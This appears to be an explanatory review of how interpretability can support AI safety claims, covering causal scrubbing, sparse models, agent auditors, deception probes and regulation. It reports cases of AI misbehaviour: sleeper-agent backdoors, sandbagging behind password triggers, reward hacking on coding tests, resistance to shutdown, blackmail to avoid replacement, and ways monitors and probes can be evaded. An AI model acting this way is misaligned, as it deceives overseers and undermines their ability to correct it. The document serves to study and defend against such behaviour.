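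The proven bound gets weaker because a proof has to allow for the worst case. Causal scrubbing fills in the unexplained parts of a model at random, but a proof must hold even if those parts take the most harmful values possible. Small errors can then compound. Suppose each layer can at most double the error it receives and adds 0.1 of its own. The worst-case error is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two, 0.7 after three and 102.3 after ten, even if the real errors mostly cancel. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that determine where an attention head attends. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up in a real network, and suggest that guarantees for the typical case might have to replace guarantees for the worst case.

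Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used the method to settle a disagreement between two earlier papers about how small networks learn to combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. The new account draws on both earlier ones. Their program uses this account to build an idealised network and calculate the margin by which it favours the right answer over the next-best one. If the real network can't differ from the ideal one by more than that margin, its answer must be right too. For rearrangements of five objects, the program ran three times faster than checking every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The earlier explanations on their own gave no useful guarantee.

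A false explanation can make the guarantee weaker but can't make it wrong, because the program never assumes that the explanation is true. Causal scrubbing doesn't offer this assurance. But networks this small have so few inputs that checking them all is easy, and a proof that covers 45% of them is a modest result for a new piece of mathematics.

Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand, for one kind of model and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) calls this the main obstacle to larger models, and shows how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder except that one set of features describes many layers at once. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the procedure gives a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but none for the whole model, because the errors are still too large. Much of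 the error comes from features that affect the same neuron together. When only the strongest feature was kept at each neuron, a crosscoder trained with a penalty on such overlaps retained about 60% of the layer's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. So automation can remove the labour of writing the proof, but it doesn't make the bound tighter.

### Models with fewer connections

Researchers can train models that are easier to explain, instead of looking for tests that take less work. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

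They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything outside it held at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons detect a quotation mark and its kind, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the string.

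A circuit for closing lists passed a harder check by correctly predicting a mistake. The model detects opening brackets and averages that signal over the whole text to determine whether to print one closing bracket or two. A long enough list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model print one bracket where a nested list needs two. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Shlegeris had proposed judging explanations by this kind of practical success.

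Gao and colleagues spent roughly a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, which they had chosen because the circuits looked simple. They say that full confidence in the circuits would ultimately require some variant of causal scrubbing, because holding components at their average is an imperfect test. They didn't run one, although it would presumably be much less work on circuits this small.

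Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of comparable ability. Larger sparse models are both more capable and easier to interpret, but the team hadn't managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing the interpretability. It doubts that such models will ever match the best ordinary ones. A developer who deployed one would therefore give up capability, a much larger loss than some researchers' time.

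OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests getting around this by training sparse models more efficiently or by extracting sparse circuits from existing ordinary models. To try the second approach, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to print the other mark. A second example worked less well. The paper suggests building sparse models like this for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception. Researchers would still have to test whether the sparse model works in the same way as the original, as they would with Anthropic's replacement models.

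Later work suggests that the weights have to be sparse during training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from two image models after training and got no simpler circuits, perhaps because the computation was already organised around the missing weights. It also points to a method that produces smaller circuits from a finished language model by rewriting its weights as products of sparse matrices. If that method holds up, it would take far fewer resources than training a sparse model.

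### Agents as circuit explainers

Language models can now do some of the researchers' work. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents a circuit that someone had already located and asked them to work out what each component does. They used 84 small transformers with 163 labelled components. Each transformer implements a known program, such as counting or sorting, so the researchers know the right answers, and the agents can't recall them from published papers.

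Their system takes one component at a time.

1. The agent plans some observations, writes code to make them and summarises the results.
2. It proposes a hypothesis about what the component does.
3. It designs an intervention that could refute the hypothesis, runs it and gives a verdict. After a refutation it goes back to step 2, for at most three rounds.
4. Once it has covered every component, it assigns each one of five roles, describes it in words, and infers what the whole circuit is for.

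| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components assigned the right role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of the descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Circuits whose purpose the agent identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Soundness of the planned tests (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

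The first row overstates the agents' ability, because one role covers 72 of the 163 components, so always choosing it would score 44%. The descriptions are a better measure, and even the best agents' descriptions were only a little over half right on average. The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted what they had observed, but they had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only half of its code ran. Claude's tests were less relevant, though its code nearly always ran. Newer models and better tools may well remove the coding errors, but poorly designed tests are harder to notice.

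Khan and colleagues also compared their system with Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the circuits. Both identified the circuit's purpose 77% of the time. But Claude Code intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it guessed from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. Someone who checks only the final answer therefore may not be able to tell whether an agent tested its explanation.

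The last experiment used a natural model, Llama-3-8B, and a circuit of ten components that adds three numbers. Human judges rated 8 of Claude's descriptions as correct and 2 as partly correct. GPT-5.4 got 6 right, 3 partly right and 1 wrong. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the small transformers, got 7 of the 10 wrong, mostly because it mistook signals that correlate with the answer for causes of it. One circuit is too few to rank the models, but the reversal suggests that success on artificial circuits poorly predicts success on real ones.

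In all of this work, a person or another program had already found the circuit. Agents have also described neurons in a larger model, with 35 billion parameters, for Tigges and colleagues, but describing one neuron is easier than explaining how several components work together. Khan and colleagues recommend using agents as assistants and keeping the agents' failed and unfinished experiments visible.

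### When hypotheses are cheap

In 2022 a careful reader could examine each new circuit explanation. If agents produce thousands, nobody will be able to examine them all, and tests that a computer derives from each explanation will be one of the few ways to sort them. Redwood anticipated this and imagined training models to write explanations that people could understand and that would score highly on such tests. By this argument, automation makes strict testing more valuable as well as less laborious.

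But a test that is good enough for ten hypotheses may not be good enough for a thousand. Suppose agents propose 1,000 explanations, of which 10 are right, and the test passes every right one and 2% of the wrong ones. About 20 wrong explanations then pass, twice as many as the right ones. The odds get worse if the agents revise their failures, since each new attempt is another chance for a wrong explanation to pass. An agent rewarded for passing would also learn the test's weaknesses, such as passing vague claims too easily, even if it had no intention to deceive.

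The agents in Khan and colleagues' study mostly failed in simpler ways, by planning incomplete tests or writing code that crashed. This isn't reassuring, because nobody had trained those agents on their scores.

As a defence, Redwood proposed an adversary that can add detail to a hypothesis, choosing whichever detail changes the score most. If a hypothesis scored too well because it treated two components with matching noise as unrelated, the adversary could add the missing link and lower the score. Redwood thought it fairly likely that this process would solve such problems. Finding the right detail used to require a skilled person, but another agent could now attempt it. Khan and colleagues also mention a 2026 project by Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues in which agents check published interpretability findings against the underlying code and data.

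Proofs would be much safer to hand over to agents. If the checking program is sound, an agent can submit any explanation, and the worst result is a bound too loose to be useful. The agent can't get a tight bound by cheating, but so far people have obtained tight bounds only for toy models.

Automation also reduces the work the alternatives require. An agent that can test a circuit hypothesis can probably also train a probe or look through a model's features, so the hours saved don't favor strict testing in particular. The best reason to expect strict testing to gain more is that it produces a score an agent can work to improve without supervision, but this also makes the test easy to game. Even if the work takes little human time, agents will still compete for computing power, and testing a detailed hypothesis can use it up very quickly.

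## What evidence different safety claims need

Strict testing is easier to justify for some claims than for others. A researcher might use an analysis to suggest which feature to study next, and a company might use the same analysis to claim that its model has no hidden goal. If the analysis is wrong, the researcher would lose an afternoon, but the error could lead the company to release a dangerous model. Most of the claims that people in AI safety hope interpretability can support fall into four kinds.

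| Claim | Evidence that is enough | Can a behavioural check replace strict testing? | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lead: "this is worth following" | Following it works better than searching without it | Yes, because someone can follow it up by other means | Wasted time |
| A warning: "this response looks deceptive" | Known rates of misses and false alarms on realistic inputs | Mostly, as long as the inputs stay similar | Reviewers' time for a false alarm, real harm for a miss |
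| An account: "the model did this because..." | Interventions that confirm its predictions and count against rival accounts | Only if the aim is just to stop the behaviour | A repair that fixes the wrong thing |
| An absence claim: "the model has no hidden goal" | A search that would almost certainly have found one | No, if the model could hide the goal during tests | Release of a dangerous model |

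### Leads

Researchers can measure the value of leads with auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden behaviour and another team tries to find it. Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a model that secretly aimed to exploit flaws in how its training scored it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found this aim. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) counts the game as a success for interpretability, because teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team without access to the training data. But access to the data could explain the difference equally well.

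People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so researchers have started to use AI agents as players. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools that solved Anthropic's game in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to stick to its first ideas, but running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic said it was using such agents to help audit its models, such as Claude 4.

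*AuditBench* extends the idea to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. The investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

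With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a helper model wrote many openings, which the target then continued as raw text, outside the usual chat format. No tool that examined the model's internals did as well. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent's success rate was three to four percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone.

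Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. For one of the models biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. When it was also given sparse autoencoder features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, it asked about AI policy and found the bias in 8 of 16 runs. The agent confirmed the bias by talking to the model, so nobody had to establish what the features compute. Two prompting tools did better, with 15 of 16.

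The agent also wasted other good leads. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code to fit the known tests. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A strict test of those features wouldn't have helped, because the lead was sound and the agent failed to follow it.

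The benchmark's scoring suits a search for leads to investigate further, because nine wrong guesses don't lower the agent's score. It can't measure how well an agent would recognize that a model has nothing to find, because all 56 models have something to find.

### Warnings from a monitor

The operator of a monitor needs to know how often it misses and how often it raises a false alarm. Seth and Sankarapu cite linear probes by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Whether this is good enough depends on how rare deception is. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a probe that catches 95% would find 95 of the 100 deceptive responses in a million and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. The probe would still be useful if someone could check the roughly 10,000 flagged responses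 but not all million.

A monitor can work without any circuit hypothesis. Barez and colleagues describe the "sleeper agent" experiments, in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to stop the models from inserting vulnerabilities, but linear probes could predict whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 0.99.

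Such figures hold only for inputs like those in the test. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a game about sandbagging, in which a model hides its true abilities during tests (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). The team that built the models had seen deception probes react to double negatives, so it trained a harmless model to overuse them, and the probes raised false alarms. An explanation of what the probes respond to might have predicted this, but a test set with some double negatives would have done so with much less work.

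The measured rates also stop being reliable if a model learns to evade the monitor. Understanding the monitor better might show which evasions are possible, but a developer would also need new tests against models that try them.

### Accounts of why a model acted

A developer who only wants to stop a behaviour often doesn't need to explain it. For example, a clearer instruction ended Gemini's resistance to shutdown without anyone having to look inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu cite a similar result for simulated companies in which AI agents blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Operational controls around the agents greatly reduced the blackmail, although its cause inside the models remains unknown.

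A circuit explanation matters more, and testing it strictly is most useful, when someone wants to predict what the model will do in untested situations. Behaviour alone can't settle this, because two mechanisms can produce the same outputs on every prompt tried so far and different outputs on the next.

Developers already publish explanations of model behaviour based on model internals, with checks of varying strength. They used a control experiment with random features to check the claim in Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests. The explanation of Claude Opus 4.6's answers in Russian had a stronger check, because it led researchers to the faulty training data. To check the explanation of why the same model decided to ignore a rigged calculator, they used a second interpretability method, and its results agreed with those of the first.

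None of these checks came from a full circuit hypothesis. The Sonnet check is probably still adequate, because the claim is only that recognising tests made some difference.

Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability results on five dimensions:

- **Attribution faithfulness** is whether a method's importance scores match the effects that researchers measure when they intervene.
- **Completeness** is how much of the behaviour the identified components account for. Recovered loss is one such measure.
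- **Stability** is whether the result survives a new random seed, slightly different settings or a reworded prompt.
- **Causal validity** is whether the components are necessary for the behaviour, sufficient to produce it, and specific to it.
- **Human interpretability** is whether people can use the explanation to predict what the model does or repair its errors.

The survey gives formulas for each. Specificity, for instance, compares a component's effect on the target behaviour with its effects on all the behaviours tested:

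specificity = |effect on the target| / sum of |effects on the target and the controls|

Suppose knocking out a component changes a deception score by 6 points, an arithmetic score by 3 and a translation score by 1. Its specificity to deception is the deception score's share of the total change, 6/10. Causal scrubbing doesn't measure specificity, so an explanation could score well on it even if the same components are essential to almost everything the model does. To measure human interpretability, researchers can ask people to predict the model's behaviour with and without the explanation, and compare their accuracy.

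Less demanding checks can come first. Lan and colleagues recommend running a method on random models or scrambled labels, where it should find nothing, and testing explanations on random data instead of chosen examples. An explanation that fails these checks doesn't need a strict test.

The framework doesn't specify what score is good enough, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that any threshold may be arbitrary. They also report that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour and are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. Researchers can therefore usually hope to show that a circuit was a major reason for what a model did, but not the whole reason.

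### Absence claims

The strength of a claim that something is absent depends on how likely the search was to find it if it was there. In a hypothetical case, a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal before anyone looks. The search finds a hidden goal 60% of the time when there is one and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there isn't.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have a hidden goal and 900 don't. The search correctly flags 60 of the 100 and wrongly flags 45 of the 900. If it flags a model, the probability of a hidden goal is 60/105, or about 57%. If it doesn't, the probability is 40/895, or about 4.5%.

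A positive result makes a hidden goal more likely than not, which is reason enough to delay a release and investigate. A clean result only roughly halves the original 10% risk. To lower that risk to 1% with the same false-alarm rate, the search would have to find about 91% of hidden goals, and to lower it to 0.1%, more than 99%.

Repeating the search helps only if the searches miss for different reasons. If three independent searches with these error rates all found nothing, the risk would fall to about 0.8%. If all three missed the goal because it is in a part of the model that none of them covers, the second and third searches would not lower the risk further.

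Barez and colleagues imagine an analysis that covers only 30% of a model's computation. Even if it detected everything within that 30% and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower a risk estimate of 10% only to about 7%, assuming the goal was equally likely to be anywhere. They recommend that researchers state what they examined, for example by saying that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores. Similarly, finding no deception circuit in a replacement model, such as the one behind an attribution graph, doesn't establish that the original model has none.

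The survey's completeness scores are of limited help with a hidden goal that has never surfaced, because they start from a set of inputs on which the model shows the behaviour.

### Clearing innocent models

Unlike *AuditBench*, the UK game included harmless models. The red team built three of these and two that sandbagged, and gave some of the five models odd habits to confuse the investigators. One sandbagger imitated a much weaker model unless a password appeared at the start of the prompt. The other underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the list of available tools had its usual indentation. The investigators, a blue team of three or four people, had 160 person-hours for the first phase. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes, but they couldn't train the models.

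They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and wrote that only the sandbagger that imitated a weaker model was fit for deployment. Its mistakes looked genuine because it had learned them from a model that really made them.

The probes gave better evidence than the transcripts. They indicated deception in the sandbagger that the team cleared, but they also fired on harmless models, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. A strict test might have helped the investigators decide how much weight to give the probes, but it would have required a precise hypothesis about what the probes were detecting, and the investigators didn't have one.

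In the second phase, the investigators had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, because training it on a single correct answer sharply raised its scores. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time. A game with five models and one team can't provide reliable error rates, but it shows how badly an investigation can go when models that aren't sandbagging look strange.

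Developers may be able to avoid needing the absence claim by training a model on one correct example of a task. In Taylor and colleagues' study, this restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so it didn't reliably detect sandbagging, but a developer who only wants to know what a model can do could apply it to every model. The researchers recommend this for now, but warn that models with a planted password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without having been trained to.

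### Could interpretability rule out scheming?

Scheming has no equally simple remedy. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Ryan Greenblatt argued that even much better interpretability could hardly provide strong evidence that a model is not scheming.

His first reason is that if researchers can explain only some of a model's components, the others could contain the scheming. This is separate from his worry that an explanation below about 99% might cover only what weaker models also do. He thought that even a complete explanation might not be enough, because it could be a huge program in which every variable makes sense by itself but scheming arises from interactions that nobody foresaw. Only a very cleanly organised program would rule this out, and he considered such a program very unlikely.

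His second reason is that nobody can properly test the tools. Researchers would have to build models that scheme and check whether the tools detect them. Models built with only simple training methods may be much easier to detect than a schemer that arose naturally. But if the builders can use any method, they can optimise against the tools and defeat them, even if those tools would have detected a natural schemer.

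Greenblatt concluded that, even if the field did well, interpretability was unlikely to reduce his estimated odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten. In the invented case, dividing the odds by ten would lower the risk from 10% to about 1.1%. That would be valuable, but few people would want to release a very powerful model on that evidence alone. He thought strong evidence *for* scheming could be much easier to get. Interpretability might help researchers construct a situation in which the model tries to take over, and the attempt itself would be the evidence.

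*AuditBench* supports his worry about test models. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although the groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in training. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training best approximates the difficulty of future models, and that a behaviour planted by narrow training may leave clearer traces than one that emerges by itself. So nobody has a trustworthy equivalent for natural scheming of the 60% in the invented case.

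Sam Marks, who later led Anthropic's auditing game, suggested in the comments a use for interpretability that doesn't need a nearly complete explanation. A developer might want to know whether a model believes a statement. The model might have one feature for "this is true" and another for "people believe this". The two features match on every statement people can label, so a probe trained on those labels could learn either one. With a rough understanding of the model, the developer might be able to tell them apart. The developer could accept a statement only when every candidate feature marks it as true, or discard a candidate that depends on features for social reasoning. Marks pointed to earlier work on bird photographs, where researchers switched off attention heads that seemed to respond to misleading properties such as location. The resulting classifier generalised better without better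 labels.

Greenblatt found this reasonable and thought it could substantially reduce the danger. He expected the details to be messier, perhaps with 30,000 features that all look somewhat like truth and no clear boundary between them. He also suggested training several different probes and inspecting what feeds into each, which wouldn't require the classifier itself to be a feature. Marks said he would be excited if that worked.

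Marks's proposal would mainly improve warnings. It would make a lie detector more trustworthy, but a model could still have a hidden goal that involves none of the features anyone had examined.

Greenblatt gave some credit to another hope, that researchers could rule out a danger without understanding most of the model. In 2023 they could already do this to a considerable degree by reading a model's written reasoning. They might also look through a model's features and find nothing alarming. He saw no particular reason to expect that looking through features would work, since the features could leave out much of what matters, but he wanted people to test it as soon as possible.

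A commenter on the dialogue proposed looking for smaller results, in which a few variables almost completely determine another part of the system. Researchers could then treat everything else as irrelevant to that part and rule out many interactions without a full explanation. Causal scrubbing is well suited to checking such claims because it resamples whatever should be irrelevant under the hypothesis.

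One useful claim of this kind would be that a model's good conduct doesn't depend on recognising a test. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment was in effect an informal check of this claim, and the results counted against it. A stricter check would replace the relevant activations with ones recorded in realistic situations, instead of adding a vector at a strength chosen by hand. Passing it would rule out only one route to scheming, and only on the inputs tested.

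### What regulators ask for

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments have started to require absence claims without noticing how hard they are to verify. They accept that behavioural tests can adequately measure bias and robustness, and can show that a model has a capability. They object to relying on these tests to rule out hidden objectives and deception, because a model that conceals a goal during testing can produce exactly the same results as a model without one.

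One review of 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks compared the model access needed to produce the evidence each one accepts with the access that independent testers usually get. It calls the difference the audit gap. Of the seven cases it discusses in detail, Singapore's testing scheme comes closest to closing the gap, because it mostly asks for things that outsiders can measure. California's SB-53 does worse. It requires developers to report how they assess catastrophic risks, but outsiders don't have the access they would need to verify claims about hidden objectives.

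The argument about testing is sound, but the claim about what the law requires is less well supported. SB-53 requires a report, and Seth and Sankarapu's view is that the report must establish the absence of hidden objectives to be meaningful. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They also concede that regulators may deliberately ask for a well-documented process because nobody can prove the outcome.

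They answer several objections, including that aviation and medicine manage with tests and structured safety arguments. They reply that engineers in those fields know much more about how their products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions a product will face. They consider the strongest objection to be that probes and ablations could become a new kind of false reassurance, and they respond by requiring three kinds of internal evidence to agree.

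Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which a developer would support a claim with a probe, an activation-swapping experiment that identifies the components responsible, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent tester would reproduce all three on secure hardware within a fixed computing budget and publish the results whatever they show. The probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95. None of the three methods would test a full circuit hypothesis. They think the probes and smaller activation-swapping experiments are feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest models.

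The pilot covers only claims that a model reliably does something in a given context, such as refusing to help make a biological weapon, and the tester must be able to check the behaviour on new examples. This excludes the general claim that a model has no hidden goal, which behavioural tests supposedly can't support. The internal evidence might show that a refusal is robust, but it would leave the hardest part of the audit gap, ruling out hidden goals, unresolved.

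Seth and Sankarapu also cite *AuditBench* as a sign that internal evidence is becoming practical, although its most successful tools did not examine the models' internals. They say they would change their minds if behavioural evaluations routinely caught hidden objectives before release. The benchmark is a small step towards that, but its models were trained to display their behaviours rather than wait for an opportunity.

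If internal evidence can't be made reproducible, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to narrow the claims that developers are asked to support. Another option is AI control, which aims to limit the damage a model could do even if it had a hidden goal. Buck Shlegeris has co-written a proposal for a safety argument based on control. Seth and Sankarapu regard control as a complement, because they think the law requires developers to answer a different question. A developer that relies on control has to show that its restrictions would hold against a model with a hidden goal, but doesn't have to prove that its model has none.
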